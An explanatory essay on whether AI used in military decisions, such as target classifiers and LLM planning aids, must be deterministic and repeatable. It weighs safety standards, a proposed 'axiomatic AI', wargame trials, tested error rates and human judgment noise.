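# Determinism and Repeatability as a Safety Requirement for Military AI Decisions

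## What repeatability means for a military AI decision

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is repeatable if it gives the same output when someone runs it again under the same conditions. Armed forces use AI to sort sensor images, rank possible targets, draft plans and guide weapons. Officers, engineers and researchers disagree about whether such systems must be repeatable before a commander may rely on them. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text by predicting one piece at a time, have sharpened the disagreement because they often answer the same question differently on different runs. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's LLM Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

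Part of the disagreement comes from habits that armies formed on older equipment. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), mechanical systems tend to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists misclassifications, fabricated outputs and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses of battlefield AI. Any of these can occur in a system that always gives the same output for the same input, so it matters what "repeatable" covers.

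### A vehicle in a drone image

A drone photographs a long vehicle parked under trees. An object classifier, a neural network that sorts images by the kind of object they show, gives the vehicle a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it resembles a missile launcher. The score is 0.83, which is above a fixed threshold of 0.80, so the software marks the vehicle as a possible launcher on an officer's screen. The officer looks at the image, weighs it against whatever else she knows, and decides whether to order a strike, send another drone or leave the vehicle alone. Software like this, which informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes, is called a decision-support system.

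A written rule, such as the threshold rule, gives the same decision from the same inputs, and anyone who has the rule and a log of the inputs can reconstruct the result, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. The classifier also only does arithmetic, though no human wrote down its logic. Two officers who see the same alert, however, may decide differently, and the demand for repeatability usually doesn't cover the officer's decision. It applies to what engineers call a deterministic pathway, a chain of processing steps from input to recommendation in which every step is deterministic and recorded.

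### Determinism and how to measure it

A formula makes "deterministic" precise:

y = f(x, w, c, s)

Here x is the input, the drone image, and y is the output. The weights w are the numbers that training sets inside the network. The seed s is the starting value for any random choices the software makes. Everything else that can affect the output goes into c: the software version, the processor, settings such as the threshold, connected databases, and any memory the system keeps from earlier runs. Together, w, c and s make up the configuration. A system is deterministic if each combination of x, w, c and s can produce only one y. A system that makes random choices by design can still be deterministic, because a random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers.

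Testers observe repeatability when they rerun a system, but this does not always show whether the system itself is deterministic. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, ask whether "same input" includes the entire state of the system, down to the hardware type and the other users' requests that a server processes alongside it. If it does, the server may well be deterministic, but an analyst who submits the same image twice may still get two answers because the analyst can neither see those conditions nor hold them constant. A system that is not deterministic can also appear repeatable. If it departs from its usual answer on one run in a hundred, ten runs will all agree about nine times in ten (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), and a tester who stops there will take it for deterministic.

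Measurement science requires testers to list their conditions. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) uses the term *repeatability condition of measurement* for repeated measurements over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. A condition qualifies only with respect to a specified set of conditions. Reproducibility, which JCGM defines separately, involves different locations, operators and measuring systems. Running the drone image twice on one server tests repeatability, while running it again on a laptop at a forward command post tests reproducibility. Testers cannot check whether a system meets a contract's requirement for "the same output under the same conditions" unless the contract lists those conditions.

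The usual measure of repeatability is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a system's decision changes when the same input is run again. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a paper on software that recommends actions for individual students, describes submitting each case ten times and counting the trials whose recommendation differs from the first.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) defines a similar-looking number, the flip rate at a fixed threshold, as the share of pairs of refitted models that disagree about the same patient. Refitting changes the weights w, so a high flip rate is not evidence that any one model gives different outputs for the same input. The distinction between one model and a refitted version of it matters for replay, which means rerunning a past decision from its recorded input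 and configuration. If a software update has since changed the weights and moved the vehicle's score from 0.83 to 0.78, an investigator who uses the new weights is testing a different system, not replaying the original decision.

### Identical bits, the same decision, the same distribution

People who ask for "the same output" may mean any of three things.

The strictest demand is for identical bits. Scores of 0.8312 and 0.8313 on two runs fail it, even though no officer would ever notice.

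If repeatability requires only that each run produce the same decision, two different scores pass as long as both are above 0.80. Scores of 0.8001 and 0.7999 fail, although they are nearly equal, because the vehicle appears on the screen after one run but not after the other.

The loosest requirement is that the distribution of decisions stay the same. Single runs may differ as long as the frequencies hold steady from one batch of runs to the next. Suppose the software flags the vehicle with probability p on each independent run. Two runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent when p is 0.9. The system could meet this requirement for years with p at 0.9, and an investigator who reran it could still get a different result from the one the officer saw.

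Identical bits guarantee the same decision, and the same decision on every run guarantees a stable distribution, but neither guarantee works in reverse. Joshi and colleagues draw up a similar scale for LLMs but rank "semantic stability", their nearest equivalent to the same decision, as the weakest requirement. That ordering suits free text, where a paraphrase does no harm, but not a yes-or-no alert. Semantic stability also covers small changes to the question. A repeatability test keeps the input x fixed, so those changes belong under robustness, the ability to keep giving correct outputs when inputs or conditions change.

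Repeatability is hard to define for text. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) defines full reproducibility as an exact match between the original and the replay for every context and seed. Its looser "statistical" level requires a minimum overlap in characters, set at 0.98 for computer code but only 0.10 for prose. Two military plans could share a tenth of their characters and recommend opposite actions, so comparing text is a poor substitute for checking whether the decision was the same.

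Not every use needs bit-for-bit repeatability. According to *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes enabling determinism for individual requests, evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests (rerunning old tests after a change) need bit-identical results, while many other LLM workloads neither need them nor benefit from them. The requirement can also apply to only one part of a system. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) designs a control layer for AI agents that issue refunds or change databases. The LLM may propose any action, but the layer that prices each proposal and then executes or downgrades it must replay bit for bit. A military version would let the LLM's suggestions vary but apply a fixed check before they reach the officer.

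### Repeatable, explainable and validated

People who call for repeatable AI usually also want explanation and validation. Explanation means that someone can explain a decision to others, such as a superior or an investigating board. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, calls AI opaque when it is unclear how or why it reaches its decisions. Validation means testing whether a system is fit for its intended use, which includes scoring its outputs against ground truth, the independently established facts. For the vehicle, ground truth might come from a patrol that walks up to it. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the data, model, rules and people that produced it. It makes all of this easier but doesn't guarantee any of it.

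A repeatable decision can still be wrong. If the patrol finds a fuel tanker, a classifier with fixed weights and a fixed configuration will still score the same image at 0.83 next month, and nobody can tell why by inspecting its weights. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, the deterministic versions of the student software have a flip rate of exactly zero by construction and decide correctly in 90 to 98 percent of cases, so they get the other 2 to 10 percent wrong every time. *JevOut* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding natural-sounding context changed a decision model's answers from right to wrong. When 100 of these cases were rerun ten times each, the model kept giving the wrong answer in 94 of them, yet still answered correctly in at least eight of ten runs without the added context.

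Making the decision explainable would not protect the tanker either. A written rule could replace the network and flag every vehicle that is longer than ten metres and carries a cylinder. The rule would never vary, and a clerk could explain it to anyone, but it would still flag the tanker.

A system can also be correct without being repeatable. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) ran LLM agents 100 times on each of two office tasks with known answers. Without constraints, one model produced its most common record of steps in only 42 percent of runs on a loan-loss calculation, yet every model succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on both tasks. The model failed the test of identical bits mostly because the wording of its plan, written before it started work, varied between runs.

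Validating a model does not make it less opaque. A classifier that finds 97 of 100 launchers in a fair test has a measured reliability, meaning how often it performs correctly under stated conditions of use. That figure describes performance on the test set, and the officer cannot tell from it why a particular vehicle scored 0.83. An LLM can give reasons, but it can produce a fluent one for each of two conflicting recommendations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that LLMs fabricate justifications and can make users more willing to accept bad advice.

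### Four uses of military AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always transfer to another. The demand for repeatability is a good example.

Repeatability fits object classifiers best. The input is a file that testers can store and resubmit, the possible outputs are few, and a vehicle has a correct identification whether or not anyone has checked it. Pfaff (2026) criticizes reliability as a standard in *From Reliability to Fit* but accepts it for models that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and retrain the model if it is faulty.

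Target nomination software ranks people or places as candidates for attack. Wood and colleagues describe the Israeli system Lavender, which combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of residence into a risk score for each person. Lavender is known mainly from reporters' interviews with intelligence analysts. The database behind such a ranking keeps changing, and a person's rank can change even when only other people's records have changed. A nomination can therefore be repeated only if someone saved the whole database as it stood at that moment. The scores are also harder to check against ground truth, because a patrol can inspect a vehicle but not a "likelihood of being a threat".

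The demand for repeatability is hard to meet with LLM planning aids, which produce courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff puts to a commander. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines an experimental one called COA-GPT. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five LLMs it tested gave answers that differed in meaning and not just in wording, though less so when the question concerned a specific incident. Newer models have replaced those five, but the problem persists in agents, LLM systems that work through many steps with tools and memory. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two staffs who put the same problem to the same planning system and receive different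 options without either having made an error, because each step feeds the next and early differences grow. Established testing assumes that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. This is already the loosest assumption, and the paper finds it under strain. Memory adds to the strain, since c can change while the version number stays the same. There is also no correct plan for the outputs to converge on. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, and counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty nobody can remove.

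In weapon control, the AI carries out the last step without an officer. Wood and colleagues cite the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose algorithm can capture a fixed target in an emergency without the operator, and Ukrainian modules that guide a drone to its target after jamming has cut the link. They think the concerns about such weapons are mostly about reliability, predictability and the likelihood of targeting mistakes. An output that varies from run to run does the most damage here, because nobody can review it before the weapon explodes. This variation is also hard to test for, because a seeker in flight never receives the same input twice and engineers can only rerun recorded sensor data or a simulation.

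There are three views on what to require of these systems. Advocates of determinism, including a U.S. Army War College team writing in War Room (2026), argue that military planning needs "precision, repeatability, and authoritative sourcing" and that LLMs cannot provide them. Advocates of tested error rates start from the view that machine learning is entirely statistical, as *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes it. They consider a system acceptable once realistic tests have shown how often it fails. Pfaff would judge the officer and the machine together by how well they understand and adapt to their surroundings.

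## The case for deterministic systems only

People who want only deterministic systems in military decisions start from what happens after a mistake, when engineers have to find the cause and a commander has to answer for the result. Their case has three premises:

1. An error that nobody can reproduce is an error that nobody can diagnose.
2. A test result carries over to the field only if the behaviour that testers observed happens again there.
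3. A commander must be able to justify a decision to other people.

The argument is that a system whose output varies from run to run causes trouble on all three counts, so commanders should rely only on systems with a deterministic pathway from input to recommendation. The U.S. Army War College team reaches this conclusion for military planning in War Room, mostly by pointing to fabricated and badly sourced answers from LLMs. The premises are older and reflect how engineers build software for aircraft and weapons, where a fault can kill people.

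### From reproducing a fault to justifying a decision

Suppose the patrol has found a fuel tanker where the drone software flagged a missile launcher, and an engineer has the saved image and configuration. If the software is deterministic, she can rerun the image, get the same score of 0.83, and then change one thing at a time. If she still gets 0.83 with last month's software but gets 0.61 after turning off image sharpening, she knows that the sharpening raised the score. After she corrects it, a single rerun shows whether the false alert is gone, and she can keep the image as a test for every later version.

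Now suppose the false alert appears on only one run in a hundred. The engineer needs about a hundred reruns, on average, to see it. She also has to rerun the system many times after every change, because one clean run no longer shows that the fault is gone. To be 95 percent confident that a fix has brought the fault rate below one in a hundred, she needs 299 clean runs in a row (0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05). For a fault rate of one in a thousand, she needs 2,995.

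So the first premise is too strong. Engineers can diagnose an intermittent fault, but doing so takes time, computing power and logs good enough to recognise it. Advocates of determinism can settle for this weaker claim, since an army at war may not have the time.

Reproducing a fault is also less useful for fixing a neural network than for fixing a written program. Engineers can usually trace a program's fault to a line of code and correct it. With a classifier there may be no such line, and retraining it to correct an error on one image changes weights that it uses for every other image.

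The second premise has some official support. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that several features of AI make it hard to generalize from particular tests: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, the large number of parameters, dependence on training data and rapid configuration changes. Determinism would help with only some of these. Even with fixed weights, a classifier's score could drop from 0.83 to 0.40 when a shadow falls across the vehicle, and a tester who had only tried the image without the shadow would not know.

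A tester who reads the rule "flag every score above 0.80" and tries a few scores on either side can work out what happens to all the others, whereas each test of a network directly covers one image. The second premise therefore supports logic that people can read more strongly than it supports determinism alone.

The third premise concerns how a commander justifies her decisions. If she tells an investigating board that she chose the northern route because the software ranked it first, and a rerun ranks the southern route first, the board will give her reason little weight. She could still defend the choice by pointing to the terrain and the enemy's position. Advocates of determinism would say that her defense should rest on reasons like these, and that the software should supply facts and stated rules she can cite, not a ranking she has to take on trust.

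### What the safety standards require

Aviation engineers use DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, to demonstrate that software is safe. According to LDRA's *The Adoption of DO-178C in Military Applications*, the standard often reaches military aircraft through supplier contracts, because many suppliers already know it from civil work. It covers software that runs on board an aircraft, not software that helps a staff make plans.

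DO-178C requires developers to write down what the software must do and then verify that it does so. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* divides verification into review, testing and analysis, where testing demonstrates to a given degree of confidence that the software meets its requirements. This process suits a rule like the 0.80 threshold, but nobody can write an equally exact requirement for what a missile launcher looks like under trees, which is why engineers train a classifier.

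Timing is part of correctness too. *Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment* (Jean, Girbal and colleagues, 2015) describes most safety-critical avionics as "hard real time", meaning that a single missed deadline counts as a failure and may be catastrophic. Rapita Systems, which sells timing analysis tools, explains that developers therefore give each task a time budget and check its worst-case execution time. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* adds memory use and the absence of runtime errors to what developers verify in the code.

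None of these requirements mentions determinism by name, but DO-178C defines the term. Rapita Systems writes that nobody can demonstrate determinism in that sense for a multicore processor, whose processing units run in parallel and compete for shared resources. Regulators still permit these processors. Their guidance, A(M)C 20-193, uses a definition from another standard, DO-297, "the ability to produce a predictable outcome" within a specific period of time and with repeatability. USAF's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* also permits multicore processors but calls for extra verification, because they can make a system's operation non-deterministic.

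DO-178C also leaves some of its reasoning unstated. The FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, sponsored a NASA project to write out the arguments "contained in, or implied by" the document. Reading DO-178C as a general ban on non-deterministic software is an interpretation, and the regulators' treatment of multicore processors is evidence against it.

The U.S. military's general standard for managing hazards is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version is Change 1, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more, and a probability below one in a million generally counts as "improbable".

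Software gets different treatment because, according to MIL-STD-882E, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has. The five control categories run from autonomous software, where nobody can step in to prevent an accident, to software with no effect on safety. This combination sets the minimum amount of checking.

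Suppose a programme office treats a strike on the wrong vehicle as a catastrophic accident. If the software controls the weapon and nobody can intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the software only informs an officer's decision and several independent safeguards exist, they can skip the code analysis. A programme manager may skip the required work for the most critical software, but must then document a high risk, which someone with the right authority must accept.

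The word "deterministic" does not appear in the standard's requirements or in its guidance on software, but two of its provisions still help the case for determinism. The government must receive the system configuration behind each decision to accept a risk and keep it for the life of the system, which gives an engineer some of what they need to reproduce a fault. The standard also does not let a programme justify software by a failure rate alone. This second provision applies less clearly to AI, since testers can run a classifier on thousands of labelled images and count its mistakes. They could not usefully do that with most of the software the standard was written to cover in 2012.

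Under both standards, people state what software must do before they trust it, but neither standard contains the rule that advocates of determinism want. The War College team wants to bring a similar way of working to planning.

### Axiomatic AI

In 2026 the team proposed "axiomatic artificial intelligence", a decision-support system that would retrieve facts instead of predicting text. Its article in War Room describes staffs that spend hours gathering information from disconnected systems and then, under time pressure, choose arbitrarily what to leave out. The commander sees a polished briefing that hides those choices.

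The proposed system would work in four steps. The article does not give an example, so this one is invented. A commander wants to know whether a company of armoured vehicles can reach a river crossing by dawn without refuelling.

The system begins with authoritative sources. The article lists doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and the unit's own shared pictures of the operation and the enemy, but not the open internet or an LLM's training data. In the example, a logistics database records 900 litres of fuel in each vehicle, a manual gives consumption as 4 litres per kilometre, and the map shows a 180-kilometre route.

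It then applies formal logic, which means explicit rules that derive a conclusion from stated facts. One rule might be that a move is feasible if the fuel on board covers the distance and leaves 100 litres in reserve. The vehicles need 4 × 180 + 100 = 820 litres and have 900, so the move is feasible.

The staff receives the result with the facts behind it. An officer who doubts the result can look up the database entry or the manual page. The system gives the same result as long as the sources and the rule stay the same.

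In the last step, the commander decides whether to move. The team insists that commanders do not need a machine to make decisions for them.

The hardest part is turning doctrine, which is prose full of words like "normally" and "sufficient", into rules that a computer can apply. The article does not explain who would do this or in what formal language, or how a commander's question would become a query. If an LLM translated the question, it would reintroduce the variation at the system's input.

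The team is more specific about the practical obstacles. Much of the data that planners need is behind permissions and security controls, which the team compares to "moats and drawbridges". It says Onebrief, a company that already makes planning software and works inside the Army's data environment, is willing to participate, and treats this as evidence that the concept is technically feasible. This is weak evidence, because willingness to try an idea doesn't show that it works. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, where the idea would be tried, currently focuses on targeting, not planning.

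Others share the team's doubts about LLMs. An article in Military Strategy Magazine, citing experiments at the War College, questions whether staff software built only on LLMs is acceptable for operational and strategic planning. However, a separate project at the college uses LLMs to create detailed wargame scenarios (War Room, 2026). The two positions are compatible because writing a scenario requires invention, which would be an error in a fuel estimate.

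### Deterministic constraint processing

William Barry, a professor of emerging technology at the War College and one of the article's authors, had tried an earlier route to determinism. He had already worked for years on AI that does not generate text freely, and War Room (2024) reports that the college used one such system as an adviser in a wargame. In 2025 he took a different idea to the Army's Training and Doctrine Command and described it on The Convergence, a podcast of the Army's Mad Scientist initiative.

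Barry calls his method deterministic constraint processing. He complains that generative AI drifts, in that it alters the user's question, loses track of what came before and wanders off the subject. His method is supposed to constrain an ordinary LLM so tightly that it behaves like a system of explicit rules. He told the podcast that the method was backed by more than 15,000 attempts to falsify its underlying theory, but he did not say how he ran them or what the results were. He also did not explain how the constraints work, beyond giving examples such as having the model answer as a historian would.

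The trial used two games that Barry had built in about a day. Both ran on ChatGPT-4 on a small laptop. In one, a coalition defended Taiwan from China in 2042. In the other, humans fought AI systems that had decided to rule them. Two of the command's experienced wargamers, Flip Boyer and Kate Kilgore, played from about 10 a.m. until nearly 4 p.m., with Barry in the room.

Boyer and Kilgore liked the game. They had about five pages of instructions and understood the first game within two turns, whereas training for one recent professional wargame had taken five working days. They could ask the software why something had happened, which is hard to do in a large game where umpires deliberate out of sight. After the first game, the players could also review their earlier moves and see which request had led to which result. Boyer saw less drift than he had expected.

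The players also found a mistake. The software had given one operation a 75 to 85 percent chance of success, then treated this as an instruction to roll a number between 75 and 85, so rolls that should have counted as successes were counted as failures. Kilgore had the software recheck the rolls and replaced the dice rule with a better one. Barry takes this as proof that players can audit the game. But his constraints also failed to prevent an elementary misreading of a probability, which a less experienced player might have missed.

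The trial did not test determinism. Nobody entered the same moves twice to see whether the same game came out, and nobody played the games on plain ChatGPT for comparison. The software's good memory is not much evidence either, because the record of a game came to about 2,500 words, which GPT-4 can take in at once without any special method. Kilgore remarked that the next players would see different options from hers, but this would also happen in a deterministic game, because other players make other choices. Two sessions can therefore show little about repeatability.

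A more basic problem is who controlled the terms in the formula for determinism, y = f(x, w, c, s). Barry controlled the input x, which includes every instruction he wrote, while OpenAI controlled the weights, the software and the servers. Barry mentioned that GPT-4 was "being degraded" at the time of the trial. Instructions can make an LLM more consistent, but they cannot make a hosted service deterministic while its owner can change it.

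Barry also set a limit on the method. In real-time war, which he called a complex adaptive environment, he would not use it.

### Objections and replies

The biggest gap in the case for axiomatic AI is the lack of measurement. The team writes that even the most advanced LLMs produced fabrications "in testing", but it gives no error rates, names no models and reports no trial of its own system against an LLM on the same staff problem. A commenter on the War Room article, signing as AxAiDev, claims to have built a prototype that had no hallucinations and cut administrative workload by 33 percent, but doesn't describe how either result was measured.

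Supporters can reply that part of their claim needs no experiment. A lookup followed by fixed logic gives the same answer whenever the data and configuration are the same, and it cannot invent a paragraph of doctrine. This is a good argument for repeatability, but it doesn't show that the answers are correct. The Army would still need to know how often the system retrieves the wrong fact, how often it has no answer, and whether staffs make better plans with it than with an LLM that cites its sources.

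A second objection is that the team misdescribes LLMs when it writes that their underlying models "evolve unpredictably through user interaction". A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed during conversations and change only when the developer updates them. Barry had said much the same on The Convergence, where he called a model's training data static and closed.

The best reply is that a staff officer can't tell why an answer changed. The provider may replace the model overnight, or the service may store notes from earlier conversations, and either can lead to a different answer to the same question the next day. The practical complaint still stands, but an army could address it without giving up LLMs by demanding a fixed version of the model with its memory switched off.

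Stale data is a problem for any system that relies on retrieval. If the vehicles in the example drove all night and the fuel record is twelve hours old, they may have 700 litres on board instead of 900. The rule still marks the move as feasible, and every officer who asks gets the same wrong answer. The formal derivation may even make things worse by making an old number look proven.

Advocates can fairly reply that an LLM connected to the same database would read the same outdated number. The axiomatic system at least identifies the entry it used, so an officer can check its age, and one correction to the database fixes the answer for everyone. A designer could also add a rule that rejects fuel records more than two hours old. These safeguards depend on sources with reliable timestamps and on staffs who check them even when tired and rushed.

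The last and most fundamental objection is that rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw, and an enemy has every reason to create others. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws on Clausewitz and on the "body count" of the Vietnam War to argue that purely mathematical or deterministic models cannot capture the uncertainty and friction of war. Barry's trial also supports the objection, since the players most enjoyed going beyond the rules. When Kilgore was told that she could choose only one action per turn, she asked for two at once, and the software worked out a version with added risks, whereas a strict rule system would have refused.

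Advocates of determinism argue that when no rule applies, a system should report that it has no answer, so that the commander knows she must decide for herself. An LLM will usually produce a fluent plan instead, without indicating that the case is new. This argument works when the deterministic system can detect that a case falls outside its rules, but often it can't. For example, the earlier rule that flags every vehicle longer than ten metres with a cylinder would also flag a fuel tanker, with no sign that anything was wrong.

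Advocates can also settle for the division of labour that AxAiDev's comment describes. Neural networks handle noisy sensor data and threat patterns, ordinary code calculates fuel, weapon ranges and safety boundaries, and a human approves the result. This uses deterministic code where rules work well, but the commander still relies on a neural network for everything the rules cannot cover, and she needs some way to decide how far to trust it.

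## The case for tested error rates

Testers can judge how far to trust a neural network by running it on many cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. Advocates of tested error rates consider a system acceptable if testers have stated its conditions of use, measured how often it fails under them and found the rate low enough for the job. They don't require a second run to give the same output. If variation between runs causes failures, the measured error rate will include them.

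### How armies accept ammunition

Armies already judge ammunition by tested error rates. A crew that fires a howitzer twice at the same settings will hit two different points, because the wind, the propellant and the barrel are never the same. The U.S. Army therefore specifies a circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the rounds should land. Its Precision Guidance Kit, a fuze that steers ordinary 155 mm shells by GPS, had to achieve a CEP of 50 metres. The Pentagon's operational test office reported a median miss of 10 metres and 90 percent confidence that the true CEP was at most 20.9 metres (DOT&E, 2016).

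Testers cannot check every fuze, because the test destroys it. *AMCP 706 248*, a U.S. Army Materiel Command handbook on ammunition, recommends that testers fire a sample from each production lot and that the result decide whether the Army accepts the whole lot. *Army's precision guidance kit achieves new acquisition milestone, demonstrates high reliability* (Calloway, 2015) reports that 41 of 42 fuzes worked in the kit's first production lot test. That is a reliability of nearly 98 percent, but the sample was small. Even if almost 11 percent of such fuzes were faulty, a sample of 42 would do at least this well about one time in twenty.

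Further firings lowered the estimate. Over the first three lots, DOT&E estimated reliability at 92.1 percent, with an 80 percent confidence interval extending down to 88.7. The requirement was 92.0 percent, so it concluded that the fuze had met the requirement "but not with confidence". It still rated the fuze suitable for use, because the shells were so accurate that they did more damage than expected despite the failures.

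*Munitions System Reliability*, a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, puts the typical reliability of conventional munitions at 95 to 99 percent. It calculates the reliability of the whole system by multiplying those of the launching platform, the dispenser and the munition. If each works 98 percent of the time, the system works about 94 percent of the time. The board also compares hitting the wrong target because of faulty target recognition software to a fuze malfunction, since the effect on the mission may be roughly the same. On this reasoning, a classifier can be treated as another component with a failure rate.

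Tests can measure an error rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is low enough. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) reports that U.S. law forbids the export of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded across the intended operational environments. The Pentagon planned to apply a similar limit to its own use of these weapons after 2018 but reversed that policy in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Cluster Munitions*, 2019).

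### Why a network with fixed weights is still statistical

A deterministic classifier can have a failure rate, as ammunition does, even though it does not vary from run to run as shells do from shot to shot. Stadelmann and colleagues explain why by describing what training does.

Training fits a flexible mathematical function to examples. In one illustration, eleven points lie close to the parabola y = x², each with a small measurement error. A computer adjusts a curve until it passes near all of them. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but it can be far off in a wide gap between two points, where there are no data to constrain it. It still gives a value of y for every x in the gap, with no sign that some of these values are little more than guesses.

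The curve is fixed once training ends, but engineers don't know which inputs the system will meet or whether the curve is right at those points. The classifier in the earlier example will make the same mistake every time it sees the same image of the fuel tanker, but nobody knows in advance how many such tankers a drone will photograph. The failure rate is the share of images in the field that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers cannot work it out from the weights, so they measure it on a test set of examples kept out of training and assume that images in the field will resemble those examples.

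A low error rate per image can still produce a high error rate per item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95 percent of individual images but needs up to 30 images to cover one large item. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.95 to the power 30, or 21.5 percent, which leaves a 78.5 percent chance of at least one error. They conclude that users should expect a wrong overall prediction every time they use the system. This is an overstatement, since the system would inspect about one in five of these items without an error.

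The calculation also assumes that errors on different images are independent, although images of one item share a camera and lighting. If the classifier always got all 30 right or all 30 wrong together, the chance of an error would be only 5 percent. Independence is a better assumption for a drone that photographs 30 vehicles in different places. The classifier would have to be right about 99.83 percent of the time on each vehicle to keep the chance of any mistake on such a flight to 5 percent. An error rate is therefore of little use to a commander unless she knows how many decisions the system will make.

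### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a classifier fails with unknown probability p, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that a series of operations without complications does not mean zero risk. For a limit of 1 percent, the formula gives 300 trials without a failure, close to the 299 that the engineer with the intermittent fault needed. For a limit of 0.001 percent, it gives 300,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to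 about 1.6 percent.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Three hundred bomblets from one shell are not 300 independent trials, because they share the same flight and fall on similar ground. Neither are 300 video frames of the same truck. An engineer who retrains a classifier on the images it got wrong can't count those images as new trials. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts at zero after any software update that changes the weights.

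Rerunning a test is an easy way to raise n, but whether it adds evidence depends on the system. Let e(x) be the probability that the system errs on input x. The overall failure rate is the average of e(x) over the inputs the system receives in use.

In a deterministic system, the error rate e(x) on an input x is either 0 or 1, and one run with a known answer shows which. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tanker, 299 more runs on that photograph will give the same label. Those runs can confirm that the system is repeatable but add no evidence about other vehicles. A tester who runs 30 images ten times each has done 300 runs but only 30 trials. If the system labels every image correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10 percent, not 1 percent.

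If the system's output varies at random, its error rate on input x, e(x), can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and testers can estimate it by rerunning that input. If the system answers one planning question correctly in all 300 runs, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it gets that question wrong at most 1 percent of the time, but they learn nothing about its error rate on other questions. With a fixed number of runs, testers estimate the overall failure rate best by using each input once, because each rerun takes the place of a new input.

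Determinism does little to reduce the number of different cases a test needs. Two classifiers that each fail on 2 percent of vehicles will each make about 200 mistakes over 10,000 different vehicles, even if only one is repeatable. This is the strongest argument for judging systems by their error rates, but it depends on knowing the right answer for every test case, which is often hard in war.

### Human judgments of the same case

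Officers and analysts don't give perfectly repeatable judgments either, so demanding repeatability only from machines can look like a double standard. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should agree. It can occur between two people who assess the same case, or when one person assesses it twice.

NATO intelligence analysts grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. In a 1975 experiment, Samet showed U.S. Army captains reports with different grades about two camps and asked which camp was more likely to come under attack. In a separate task, the captains gave a probability for each combination of grades. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the captain's choice or favoured neither camp. Because the captains answered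 different questions in the two tasks, the experiment measured whether their answers were consistent with each other, not whether they would answer an identical question the same way again.

Judgments about civilian casualties also differ widely. For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 960 U.S. citizens how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. Unlike the laypeople, the officers and experts took relevant factors into account, but the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that they disagreed on how many civilian casualties would be excessive. Israeli officers tolerated fewer casualties than American officers did. A follow-up paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt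 on whether the experts can give practical guidance.

These findings undermine the claim that an army may rely only on repeatable judgments, since armies have always relied on people. But they don't show that variation is harmless. An advocate of determinism could also cite Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who treat noise as a fault and discuss, as one remedy, replacing some judgments with rules or algorithms that apply the same standard every time.

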